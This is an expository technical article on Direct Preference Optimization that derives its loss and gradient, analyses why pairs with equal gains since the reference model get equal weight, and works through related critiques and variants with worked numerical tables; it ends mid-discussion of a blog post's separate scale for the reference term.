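# Why DPO treats all preference pairs alike: equal weight for pairs the reference model ranks correctly and pairs it ranks wrongly

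## How DPO learns from pairs of answers

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where a person or another model has marked one answer as better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers had until then used to fit models to human preferences. DPO measures progress on each pair relative to a frozen model, usually a copy of the model from the start of training.

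The frozen copy may already favour the better answer in some pairs and the worse answer in others. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that DPO is badly suited to correcting the pairs the copy gets wrong. Judging this criticism requires knowing the exact form of the loss, the quantity that training minimises.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and likelihoods

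A language model is first trained to predict text. Given a prompt and any text that has followed it so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). At this stage, it is not yet an assistant. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to later-stage training, points out that the model may follow a quiz question with another one instead of answering it, because quiz questions in its training text usually come in lists.

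Developers first address this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect prompts with good responses and adjust the model's parameters to make those responses more probable. SFT gives the model examples to imitate but no information about which of two plausible answers is worse. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned several models on only the preferred answers from preference datasets and found no significant increase in how often the models assigned the preferred answer a higher likelihood than the rejected one.

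DPO learns from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l (w for "win", l for "lose"). Most public datasets rely on a single rater or release only the majority verdict, so a pair records which answer won but usually not by how much.

To compare two responses under a model, one needs the probability of each response as a whole. This is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the prompt and the tokens before it. Products of several hundred such numbers are tiny, so practitioners add logarithms instead:

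log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … 

Here π is a model and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the response y. The sum is the response's log-likelihood. No term can be above zero, so longer responses tend to score lower whatever their quality. If a model gives every token a probability of one half, a response of 100 tokens has a log-likelihood of about −69 and one of 200 tokens about −139. This matters for preference data because chosen responses are usually longer than rejected ones. Dividing by the number of tokens gives the length-normalised log-likelihood, which removes most of the effect, though Chen and colleagues caution that it is unclear how to sample text from a length-normalised model.

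### From a reward to the DPO loss

The link between scores and preferences comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each response has a numerical reward r(x, y) and that the probability of a rater preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

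The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. A reward gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding the same constant to both rewards does not change the probability, and the derivation below depends on this.

Classic RLHF uses this model in two stages. Developers first fit a separate network, the reward model, to the preference pairs. They then train the language model by reinforcement learning to produce responses with high reward, subject to a penalty for drifting. In the notation that follows, πθ is the policy, meaning the language model under training with its parameters θ, and πref is the reference model, the frozen one. The objective is to maximise

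average of r(x, y) − β · KL(πθ ‖ πref)

over prompts from the dataset and responses sampled from the policy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To compute it, one samples responses from the policy and averages the logarithm of how much more probable each is under the policy than under the reference. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the policy concentrates on responses that the reference considers unlikely. The positive number β sets the price of that drift.

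Rafailov and colleagues showed that one can reach the same objective without a reward model and without reinforcement learning. The argument has four steps.

1. Find the best policy for a given reward. Maximising the objective is the same as minimising the average of log[π(y | x) / (πref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β))]. Once one rescales the denominator so that it sums to one over all responses, this average is itself a KL divergence plus a constant, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum only when its two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore π*(y | x) = πref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) is the rescaling constant. In words, it is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by a factor that rises with its reward.

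2. Solve that equation for the reward. Taking logarithms gives r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / πref(y | x)] + β log Z(x). Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since it is a sum over every possible response.

3. Put this reward into the Bradley–Terry model. The two responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the term β log Z(x) is the same for both and cancels in the subtraction.

4. Put the trainable policy πθ in the place of π*, and choose θ so that the recorded preferences become as probable as possible. This means minimising the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability, averaged over the dataset.

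What remains of the reward after step 3 is β log[πθ(y | x) / πref(y | x)], which DPO treats as its own estimate of how good a response is. Researchers call it the implicit reward. The loss contains the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and its four log-likelihoods can be regrouped by model instead of by response. Let the policy margin Δθ be the policy's log-likelihood of the chosen response minus its log-likelihood of the rejected response, and let the reference margin Δref be the same difference under the reference model. The loss on one pair is then

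−log σ(β(Δθ − Δref))

The relative margin, Δθ − Δref, measures how much training has widened the gap in favour of the chosen response, starting from the reference model.

For example, suppose the reference model gives the chosen response a log-likelihood of −60 and the rejected response −56, so Δref = −4. The policy starts as a copy of the reference, so Δθ is also −4, the relative margin is zero, and the loss is −log(0.5), or about 0.693. After some training, the policy gives the chosen response −58 and the rejected response −64. Now Δθ = 6 and the relative margin is 10. With β = 0.1, a common default, the loss is −log σ(1), or about 0.313, and the policy's implicit rewards correspond to a 73% probability that a rater would prefer the chosen response. As the relative margin grows further, the loss and the pair's influence on the parameters both approach zero.

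Most of the improvement in this example comes from the rejected response falling by 8, and only a little from the chosen one rising by 2. The loss does not distinguish between these two changes. Lambert's *Lecture 6*, from a course on RLHF and post-training, shows a run on a small Olmo model in which the gap between the implicit rewards widens while the likelihood of the chosen response can still drift downward.

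### What the reference model is for

In RLHF, a reward model is reliable only on responses similar to those it was trained on. An unconstrained policy will find text that scores well for bad reasons, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The KL penalty limits both problems by keeping the policy close to the reference model. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, and its loss has no separate KL term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the constraint enters implicitly, through πref in the loss.

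The reference is normally the SFT model that DPO training starts from. If that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend fine-tuning a substitute on the chosen responses. Because the reference never changes, one can compute its log-likelihoods once and store them, which Lambert estimates cuts peak memory use by about half. When training starts from a copy of the reference, every pair begins with a relative margin of zero and a loss of 0.693, whatever its reference margin.

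A larger β holds the policy closer to the reference, and a smaller one lets it move further. Values from different reports are hard to compare because some developers apply the loss to length-normalised log-likelihoods. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on a family of open Swiss models, uses β = 25 in a length-normalised stage and β = 0.1 in another stage. For two responses of 250 tokens each, these values scale the log-likelihoods equally, because 25 times the per-token average equals 0.1 times the sum.

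### Datasets and benchmarks

Researchers studying DPO often use two datasets. Anthropic's HH-RLHF contains about 170,000 dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, each ending in two alternative responses with a human judgement of which is better. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rates four responses to each prompt. Researchers commonly use a version of UltraFeedback reduced to pairs, with 61,135 for training and 2,000 for testing, according to *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025).

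Newer training recipes often deliberately pair a stronger response with a weaker one. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes pairs in which a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen response and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected one. Xu and colleagues generated responses with a pool of 24 models and kept the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring response to each prompt. Results from the older datasets, where the two responses can be close in quality, may not carry over to pairs like these.

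The usual benchmarks evaluate the answers a trained model writes, not how it ranks the pairs in a dataset. In AlpacaEval 2, a judge model compares the tested model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, and the raw win rate is the share of comparisons the tested model wins. Judges favour long answers, so a model can raise its raw win rate by writing more. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) therefore added a length-controlled win rate. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), a logistic regression predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model and the difference in length, and the length-controlled win rate is the average of these predictions with the length effect removed. This correction raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between models, from 0.93 to 0.98. Arena-Hard also uses a judge and a baseline, with difficult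 prompts drawn from Chatbot Arena; its first version has 500 prompts.

Small differences on these benchmarks deserve little weight. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29% by changing only the length that the instructions asked for. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, AlpacaEval is among the noisiest evaluations, with an average standard deviation of about 1.2 points between repeated runs of the same model.

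### Where developers use DPO now

DPO is mostly one short stage among several in the model reports of 2025 and 2026. *Olmo 3* places it between SFT and reinforcement learning, and the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 69.1 after SFT to 78.6 after DPO, then fell to 74.2 after reinforcement learning. Instella-MoE follows the same order with 150,000 pairs, and *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a DPO stage of only 140 updates on 128 pairs each, before further rounds of reinforcement learning and SFT. Other developers apply DPO after reinforcement learning, and often online. In online DPO, the current policy writes new responses during training, and a judge or reward model sorts them into pairs. Xu and colleagues found that online DPO alone made their 70-billion-parameter model's answers short and brittle, so they trained on a fixed dataset first;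 the two stages together raised its average on their development benchmarks from 55.3% to 61.2%. Mistral AI's *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that online DPO clearly beat the offline version at matching human preferences, and *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) also describes an online stage. Rufus-Air's developers used reinforcement learning against a reward model instead of DPO, because they wanted the training signal to act on the policy's own responses (*Rufus-Air*, 2026). Lambert thinks that most laboratories have the engineering resources for methods with higher peak performance, and that DPO can produce a good model but not the best one.

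## Why DPO gives equal credit to pairs the reference model ranks correctly and wrongly

The DPO loss on a pair depends only on the relative margin Δθ − Δref. Two pairs with the same relative margin therefore have the same loss, even if the reference model ranks one correctly and the other wrongly. Jang (2024), in *Modulated Intervention Preference Optimization (MIPO)*, criticized DPO for this and proposed a variant that relies less on the reference model for pairs that model ranks badly.

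### Jang's two pairs

Jang compares an easy pair, which the reference model already ranks well, with a hard pair, which it ranks badly. Ideally, training would change little on the easy pair and a lot on the hard one. If training raises the log-likelihood of the chosen response by the same amount α on both pairs and leaves the log-likelihoods of the rejected responses unchanged, both pairs have a relative margin of α and a loss of −log σ(βα). Jang concludes that the two gains hold "equal significance" in DPO, and expects DPO to train too much on easy pairs and too little on hard ones.

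The losses are equal by algebra for any combination of changes that widens the gap by α. The prediction of over- and under-training also depends on how quickly the gap widens for each kind of pair during a real run, which the algebra does not determine.

Jang decides which pairs are easy by comparing length-normalised log-likelihoods, whereas standard DPO uses sums, and the two can disagree. Suppose a chosen response has 200 tokens with an average log-likelihood of −1.0 per token, and a rejected response has 100 tokens with an average of −1.2. Under the reference model, the chosen response scores 0.2 higher per token, but its total is −200 against −120 for the rejected one, so Δref = −80. This pair is easy by Jang's measure and very hard by the summed one. The equal-credit argument holds under either definition, because once the gain is fixed, neither measure of the reference's ranking affects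 the loss. But experimental findings about "hard pairs" may depend on the definition.

### From the loss to the pair weight

The gradient of the loss gives the direction and size of each parameter change during training. To find it, we write the loss on one pair as −log σ(z), where z = β(Δθ − Δref).

1. Differentiate the loss with respect to z. The derivative of σ(z) is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), so the derivative of −log σ(z) is −(1 − σ(z)), which equals −σ(−z).

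2. Differentiate z with respect to the policy's parameters θ. The reference model is frozen, so Δref is a constant and drops out. This leaves β∇Δθ, where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to θ.

3. Multiply the two results, by the chain rule:

∇loss = −β · σ(−β(Δθ − Δref)) · ∇Δθ

The last factor, ∇Δθ, is the gradient of the chosen response's log-likelihood minus that of the rejected response. Gradient descent moves against the gradient of the loss, so each step on a pair pushes the chosen response up relative to the rejected one. The setting β is the same for every pair. The middle factor is the pair weight, and it is the only place where the reference model enters. (The appendix of *Direct Preference Optimization* prints this result with the chosen and rejected responses swapped inside the sigmoid. The version in the body of the paper is correct.)

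Since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), the pair weight is also the probability that the implicit rewards assign to the opposite of the recorded preference. If the recorded preference has probability 0.73, the weight is 0.27.

In a standard run, every relative margin starts at zero, so every pair weight starts at σ(0) = 1/2. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) derive the same value in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*. Jang gives the starting loss as 0, but that is the relative margin, and the loss starts at log 2 (0.693). The error doesn't affect the argument, which requires only that all pairs start equal.

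From there, the weight and the loss follow the gain since the reference. With β = 0.1:

| Gain (Δθ − Δref) | Pair weight | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.731 | 1.313 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.450 | 0.598 |
| 10 | 0.269 | 0.313 |
| 20 | 0.119 | 0.127 |
| 40 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

To put numbers on Jang's example, suppose the easy pair has a reference margin of +3 and the hard pair has one of −3. Under the reference model, the chosen response is about 20 times as likely as the rejected one in the easy pair, and about one-twentieth as likely in the hard pair. If training raises both margins by 2, the policy margins are 5 and −1. The chosen response is now about 148 times as likely as the rejected one in the easy pair, but the policy still ranks the hard pair wrongly, with the rejected response about 2.7 times as likely as the chosen one. DPO nevertheless gives both pairs the same weight, 0.450,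 and the same loss, 0.598.

If the reference model were removed from the formula by setting Δref to zero, the easy pair would have a weight of 0.378 and the hard pair 0.525. DPO's weights therefore don't depend on how well the reference model ranks a pair because the formula includes the comparison with that model.

### Equal weights and unequal updates

Two pairs with the same weight can still change the model by very different amounts, because ∇Δθ differs from pair to pair. Cai and colleagues show this in a simplified model of DPO where each response has a fixed list of features. The update from a pair is its weight times the difference between its two responses' features, so at the same weight, doubling that difference doubles the update.

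Their measurements on real models suggest the same thing. They trained students from the Qwen2.5 family on pairs in which a stronger teacher wrote the chosen response, and they varied which model wrote the rejected one. For a 14-billion-parameter student, they averaged the gradients of the rejected responses' log-likelihoods over 128 prompts at the start of DPO, when every pair weight is 1/2. The average had a norm (overall size) of 3.146 when a 0.5-billion-parameter model had written the rejected responses and 1.559 when the student had written them. The initial push against the rejected responses was thus about twice as large with the smaller model's responses. The reference model also assigned higher likelihood to the student's own responses, so harder pairs may begin with smaller updates. This is only weak evidence, because the comparison is between whole datasets and the responses differ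 in other ways too.

Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, give one reason why updates are unequal. The gradient of a log-likelihood is ∇πθ/πθ, so dividing by a small probability enlarges the update on an unlikely response. This effect is limited because ∇πθ also shrinks as the probability falls. For a single token, the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to the token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) is one minus the token's probability, which is close to 1 for an unlikely token and close to 0 for a nearly certain one.

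Jang's claim of equal credit therefore applies to the loss and the pair weight. DPO may still move the parameters by different amounts for easy and hard pairs.

### Two senses of "ranked correctly"

Rafailov and colleagues' description of the same weight seems to contradict Jang. *Direct Preference Optimization* calls it a dynamic importance weight for each example and labels it "higher weight when reward estimate is wrong". If DPO gives more weight to pairs that its reward estimate ranks wrongly, it does not seem to treat all pairs alike.

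The two accounts use different standards of what is wrong. Chen and colleagues separate them as ranking accuracy and reward accuracy. By likelihood, the policy ranks a pair correctly if it gives the chosen response the higher probability, so that Δθ is above zero. By implicit reward, it ranks the pair correctly if the chosen response has gained on the rejected one since the reference, so that Δθ is above Δref. With β = 0.1 and reference margins of +3 and −3, all four combinations can occur:

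| Reference margin | Policy margin | By likelihood | By implicit reward | Pair weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | +5 | correct | correct | 0.450 |
| −3 | −1 | wrong | correct | 0.450 |
| +3 | +1 | correct | wrong | 0.550 |
| −3 | −5 | wrong | wrong | 0.550 |

The weight depends on the implicit reward, not on whether the policy ranks the pair correctly by likelihood. An easy pair that has slipped from +3 to +1 gets a weight of 0.550, although the policy still ranks it correctly. A hard pair that has improved from −3 to −1 gets 0.450, although the policy still ranks it wrongly. So Rafailov and colleagues are right that the weights vary during training, and Jang is right that equal gains get equal weights. DPO treats pairs alike only in the sense that, for a given gain, the weight does not depend on Δref.

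The right standard depends on what one wants from the model. Chen and colleagues consider the likelihood ranking more important in practice, because a deployed model generates text from πθ, not from the ratio of πθ to πref. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, cite earlier work in which the two rankings agreed on only about 50% of pairs after DPO. At that level of agreement, high reward accuracy during training is a poor indicator of how many pairs the model ranks correctly by likelihood.

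The same ambiguity affects proposals to change DPO. *FocalPO* (2025) aims to shift training towards pairs "the model already ranks correctly", but it identifies them by the gap in implicit reward between the two responses. At the start of a standard run that gap is zero for every pair, so no pair counts as ranked correctly or incorrectly, even if the reference model gives one response a much higher likelihood than the other.

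Two 2025 papers connect the weight to the reference model's ranking. *Pre-DPO* (Pan, Shen and colleagues) calls the reference a "data weight adjuster" that favours pairs it ranks well. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* argues that when the reference misranks a pair, the sigmoid moves towards its flat region and the gradient shrinks. Both descriptions are correct for pairs with the same policy margin. With Δθ = 0 and β = 0.1, a reference margin of +3 gives a weight of 0.574, and one of −3 gives 0.426. But for both policy margins to be 0, the policy must have moved away from the reference, lowering the margin by 3 on the first pair and raising it by 3 on the second. Standard training starts with the policy equal to the reference, so the two margins cancel on every pair, and the sigmoid is no closer to its flat region on pairs the reference misranks than on any others.

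The cancellation fails if the policy and the reference start as different models. Pan and colleagues deliberately use different starting models, so the weights differ between pairs from the first step. In standard DPO, the average weights of easy and hard pairs can also diverge during training, but only if the policy's margin relative to the reference grows more for one group than for the other.

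### What happens without the weight

A method that treated all pairs uniformly would keep every weight fixed at the same value. Rafailov and colleagues report that removing DPO's weighting coefficient can make the language model degenerate. The resulting baseline, which they call unlikelihood, maximises the chosen response's log-likelihood minus the rejected response's. The appendix shows two of its summaries of Reddit posts, and both break down into the word "when" repeated. They used the baseline in their experiments on movie-review sentiment, a simpler task, but left it out of the summarisation and dialogue comparisons because its responses there were generally meaningless.

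The DPO paper attributes the unweighted objective's failure to unconstrained minimisation of likelihood, and the formula supports this. A log-likelihood has no lower limit, so making the rejected response less likely always improves the unweighted objective. In DPO, the weight on a pair approaches zero as the model's gain over the reference model on that pair grows, so the pressure to lower the rejected response's likelihood fades.

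The reference model enters the gradient only through the pair weight, so this ablation removes both. The result is good evidence that a pair's weight has to shrink at some point, though it consists of examples rather than a measured failure rate. It gives no reason for the weight to shrink at the same gain on easy and hard pairs, and Jang disputes that it should. It also doesn't show that equal weights at the start are harmful. Pan and colleagues mention the danger of a constant weight when they criticise the near-uniform weights early in training, but in standard DPO those weights begin to change as soon as the policy does.

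### Similar complaints about strength and reliability

Critics also say DPO treats all pairs equally when they mean something else. One can test each proposed correction simply by applying it to the easy and hard pairs above, which both have a gain of 2, and checking whether it gives them different weights.

One such complaint concerns how strongly raters prefer the chosen response. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, object that DPO uses only the order of two responses. An annotator may find one answer slightly clearer than another, or may reject an answer outright because it is toxic, and the loss has the same form in both cases. Their method, ODPO, subtracts an offset from the gap in implicit rewards before applying the sigmoid:

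−log σ(β(Δθ − Δref) − offset)

The offset grows with the difference between the two responses' scores, which can come from human ratings or a classifier. With a larger offset, the gap must grow wider before the update weakens. If the easy and hard pairs have the same score difference, they get the same offset. An offset of 0.5, for example, raises both weights from 0.450 to 0.574. The weights remain equal, so ODPO does not address Jang's objection.

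Strength of preference seems to matter in its own right. Amini and colleagues trained GPT2-Large to write positive movie reviews and compared runs by the reward they achieved and how far they drifted from the starting model. ODPO produced all of the runs that no other run beat on both measures when training used 5,000 or 10,000 pairs, and 66% of them when it used 7,500. *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a related experiment on image generators. Training on the pairs with the widest gap in reward-model scores was fastest and gave the best final results, training on the pairs with the narrowest gap was slow, and training on all pairs fell in between. Neither experiment sorted pairs by the reference model's ranking.

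The strength of a preference also makes it harder to classify pairs as easy or hard. Jang concedes that some chosen responses are only subtly better than the rejected ones. A model that ranks such a pair well may still have only a small margin on it, so a small reference margin does not always mean much is left to learn.

A separate criticism of DPO is that it assumes every label is correct. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) studies datasets in which some preferences are reversed, and discusses an earlier remedy, Eric Mitchell's conservative DPO. If ε is the assumed share of reversed labels, conservative DPO adds 1 − ε times the ordinary loss to ε times the loss with the two responses swapped. Differentiating this sum as before gives a pair weight of σ(−z) − ε. With ε = 0.1, the weights of the easy and hard pairs both fall from 0.450 to 0.350, so they are still equal.

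*ROPO* (2024) criticizes DPO for its unequal weights. DPO gives a pair more weight the more the implicit reward disagrees with the label, so when the reward rightly disagrees with a wrong label, DPO trains harder on the error. Houliston and colleagues raise this problem together with DPO's neglect of preference strength, which is one reason the two complaints are easy to confuse.

In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) try to correct doubtful labels during training. Their method standardises each pair's relative margin against a running average. It treats a margin well above average as evidence that the label is right, one well below average as evidence that it is reversed, and one near the average as a sign of a possible tie. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, its mean win rate against ordinary DPO was 60.5%, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. The relative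 margin still measures the gain since the reference, so the easy and hard pairs would receive the same correction. A strongly negative reference margin may mark a pair that the model has yet to learn or a pair with the wrong label. The relative margin can't distinguish the two at the start of training, when it is zero for both, so the method begins with a period of ordinary DPO.

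## How the reference model sets the point at which training on a pair fades

DPO gives easy and hard pairs equal weights for equal gains, but the pairs start from different policy margins. As the policy margin Δθ rises, a pair's weight falls along an S-shaped curve that passes through 1/2 where Δθ equals the reference margin Δref. The midpoint is at +3 for a pair with a reference margin of +3, and at −3 for a pair with a reference margin of −3.

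The reference margin therefore acts as a target for each pair. In a standard run, the policy margin starts at this target. Once the policy margin passes the target, the pair's weight drops below 1/2 and training on the pair starts to fade.

### Targets below zero

If the reference model ranks a pair correctly, the target is positive, and a policy that exceeds it also ranks the pair correctly. If the reference model ranks the pair wrongly, the target is negative, and the policy can exceed it while still giving the rejected response the higher likelihood. Yuan and colleagues call this premature satisfaction.

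Their example has the same margins as the hard pair in the previous section, Δref = −3 and Δθ = −1, but β is 1 instead of 0.1. The weight has already fallen from 0.5 to 0.119, although the policy still ranks the pair wrongly. Without the reference term, the weight would be 0.731. If z is β times the relative margin, the weight stays below e^(−z) for any positive z, so it continues to fall quickly as the relative margin grows.

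*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem using the margin ranking loss, a standard loss for training ranking systems. For a preferred item with score s_w and another with score s_l, this loss is max(0, m − (s_w − s_l)). It reaches zero once the preferred item leads by the target margin m, which is normally zero or positive. With log-likelihoods as the scores and Δref as the target margin, the loss becomes max(0, Δref − Δθ).

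Yang and colleagues prove that the DPO loss divided by β approaches this expression as β grows. Let u be the gain Δθ − Δref. If u is positive, the DPO loss is log(1 + e^(−βu)). If u is negative, the loss equals −βu + log(1 + e^(βu)). The logarithm is at most log 2 in both cases, so after dividing by β it approaches 0 as β grows. The limit is therefore 0 for a positive gain and −u for a negative one. This makes DPO a smoothed margin ranking loss whose target margin, Δref, can be negative.

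The rounding is considerable at common settings. With β = 0.1 and a gain of zero, the ranking loss is 0, while the DPO loss divided by β is 6.9.

Yang and colleagues define an "undesirable solution space" of policies with Δref < Δθ < 0. For such a policy the loss on the pair is below its starting value of 0.693, yet the rejected response is still likelier. They argue that policies can become trapped there because the gradient weakens as Δθ rises towards 0. (They also argue that DPO and RLHF then pursue different objectives, which is a separate dispute.)

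"Trapped" is too strong for a pair considered on its own, because every misranked pair has to cross this region to be ranked correctly, the loss keeps falling as Δθ rises, and the weight never reaches zero. In their proof, Yang and colleagues say the weight tends to zero as Δθ approaches 0, but it tends to σ(βΔref), a fixed positive number that can be close to 1/2. How serious premature satisfaction is depends on the size of that number.

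### How low the loss must go

Chen and colleagues state the condition for a correct ranking by likelihood in terms of the loss. Their Theorem 4.1, which counts ties as correct, says that Δθ ≥ 0 if and only if the loss on the pair is at most

−log σ(−βΔref)

The proof uses the fact that −log σ(z) strictly decreases as z rises. The loss on the pair, −log σ(β(Δθ − Δref)), is therefore at most −log σ(−βΔref) if and only if β(Δθ − Δref) ≥ −βΔref. Since β is positive, this is equivalent to Δθ ≥ 0.

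The threshold is simply the loss at the moment when the two responses are equally likely. With β = 0.1 and a starting loss of 0.693, it takes these values:

| Reference margin | Highest loss with a correct ranking |
|---|---|
| +3 | 0.854 |
| −3 | 0.554 |
| −20 | 0.127 |
| −50 | 0.0067 |

The margin of the pair at +3 can shrink somewhat and the pair will still be ranked correctly. For the pair at −3 to be ranked correctly, its loss must fall by a fifth, and for the pair at −50, by 99%.

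The loss alone therefore does not show whether the policy ranks a pair correctly. With β = 0.1, a loss of 0.5 corresponds to a gain of about 4.3 in the log-probability margin between the preferred and rejected responses. That gain corrects a pair that starts at −3, moving it to +1.3, but a pair that starts at −20 only reaches −15.7 and is still ranked wrongly. The average loss can thus fall a long way while few rankings change.

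The theorem alone doesn't establish Chen and colleagues' conclusion that even mild errors in the reference model can make it "virtually impossible" for DPO to correct a ranking. It translates a condition on the margin into a condition on the loss, and the translation depends on β. If β is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the loss threshold for a reference margin of −50 rises from 0.0067 to 0.474, although the policy margin still has to rise by 50. A tiny threshold shows that the loss is nearly flat by the time the ranking changes, but not how long training takes to reach that point.

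Some errors in real data are very large. Chen and colleagues list pairs from HH-RLHF that are hard for the open model Pythia-2.8B. Three have reference margins of about −458, −423 and −419. In the first, a user has just said that they will look up reviews of a VPN service. The chosen response is a long paragraph of advice on comparing such services, and the rejected response is "You're welcome." Much of this error must come from the difference in length. With β = 0.1, the loss on this pair would have to fall to about 10⁻²⁰ before the model ranked it correctly.

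At the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, the losses for these three pairs averaged 3.05, 2.2 and 0.95 over three training runs. All three averages are above the starting value of 0.693, so each pair had moved in the wrong direction in at least one run. A pair's weight rises above 1/2 when that happens, so training fading too early is not the main obstacle for these pairs. The most likely explanation is that updates from other pairs outweighed each pair's own.

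The same paper lists three pairs with very small errors, between 0.26 and 0.45, as easy to flip. With β = 0.1, their thresholds would be between 0.67 and 0.68. Two of them had average losses of 0.19 and 0.16, low enough for a correct ranking in all three runs at that β. The third had the smallest error, but its average loss was 0.86, above the threshold, so even a very small reference error does not guarantee that DPO will correct the pair.

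### How much depends on β

If the reference margin is negative, its size |Δref| is the reference error, the gain that the policy needs for a correct ranking. When the policy reaches that point, the remaining weight is σ(−β|Δref|):

| Reference error | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.493 | 0.426 | 0.047 |
| 20 | 0.450 | 0.119 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 50 | 0.378 | 0.0067 | 2 × 10⁻²² |

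Premature satisfaction can be severe or negligible, depending on the product of β and the error. At β = 0.1, a pair with an error of 3 keeps most of its starting weight until the policy ranks it correctly, while a pair with an error of 50 has lost almost all of its weight by that point. At β = 0.01, the pair with an error of 50 still has about three quarters of its starting weight when the policy ranks it correctly.

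The example by Yuan and colleagues uses β = 1, far above the values in their experiments. They chose between 0.01 and 0.1 for standard DPO and used 0.01 in their controlled comparison of DPO with their modified version. At β = 0.01, the pair in the example would have a weight of 0.495 instead of 0.119, and the policy would need a gain of 200 to bring the weight down to 0.119.

Real reference errors, however, are often much larger than 3. Yang and colleagues measured the reference margins of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on a version of UltraFeedback and found a standard deviation of 46.69, so errors of 20 and 50 are realistic. Negative margins are also common. Yuan and colleagues found them on about 45% of UltraFeedback pairs, even with a reference model that had already been through preference training. At β = 0.1, the value Yang and colleagues used for their measurement,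 many pairs would lose most of their weight before the policy ranked them correctly.

### How long a correction takes

The weight at the moment of correction describes only the end of the process. We can estimate the whole delay by modelling one pair trained in isolation by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

1. Under gradient flow, the parameters move at a rate equal to minus the gradient of the loss. With w for the pair weight, dθ/dt = βw∇Δθ.

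2. The policy margin rises at the rate ∇Δθ · dθ/dt, which is βw‖∇Δθ‖². Assume that ‖∇Δθ‖², the squared length of the margin's gradient, stays constant during training. We can then choose the unit of time so that β‖∇Δθ‖² = 1, and the margin rises at the rate w.

3. Let u be the gain since the reference. The weight is σ(−βu) = 1/(1 + e^(βu)), so du/dt = 1/(1 + e^(βu)). Rearranged, this is (1 + e^(βu)) du = dt.

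4. A pair with a reference error of g becomes correctly ranked when u reaches g. Integrating from u = 0 to u = g gives the time to correction:

T = g + (e^(βg) − 1)/β

If the weight stayed at 1/2 throughout, the time would be 2g. The table compares the two:

| Reference error g | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 0.01 | Weight fixed at 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 6 |
| 20 | 84 | 42 | 40 |
| 50 | 1,524 | 115 | 100 |

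At β = 0.1, the fading weight adds 8% to the time needed to correct an error of 3, roughly doubles it for an error of 20, and multiplies it by 15 for an error of 50. Most of the delay comes near the end. For an error of 50, the first 40 units of gain take 576 units of time and the last 10 take 948.

The unit of time depends on β, so the columns for the two values of β use different units. With plain gradient descent at the same learning rate, one unit at β = 0.01 lasts ten times as long as one at β = 0.1. The 115 units for the largest error at β = 0.01 would then equal about 1,150 units at β = 0.1, not much less than the 1,524 in that column. Lowering β keeps the weight from fading but also shrinks every update. In practice, developers mostly use adaptive optimisers, which divide each update by the recent size of the gradients, so a factor common to all pairs, such as β, largely cancels.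 Chen and colleagues used the adaptive optimiser RMSProp, and Yuan and colleagues used AdamW, which is also adaptive.

In this simplified setting, equal weights produce equal gains. Suppose two pairs have reference margins of +50 and −50, and ‖∇Δθ‖² is the same for both. After 84 units of time at β = 0.1, each has gained 20. The easy pair, which needed no correction, is now at +70, while the hard pair is still ranked wrongly at −30. Jang expected this pattern of over- and under-training.

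Real training departs from the calculation because the gradient of the margin differs between pairs and changes as the model learns. All pairs also share the same parameters, so an update on one can help or harm another, and the three very hard pairs from HH-RLHF suggest that the harm can be large. The formula is best read as an estimate of how much the fading weight slows training on a pair, all else being equal.

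### A separate scale for the reference term

Kyunghyun Cho, in *Continued musing on DPO*, a blog post, gives the reference margin its own scale, γ. (He is one of Chen's co-authors, and not the Cho of *PLC-DPO*.) The loss on a pair becomes

log(1 + exp(−(βΔθ − γΔref)))

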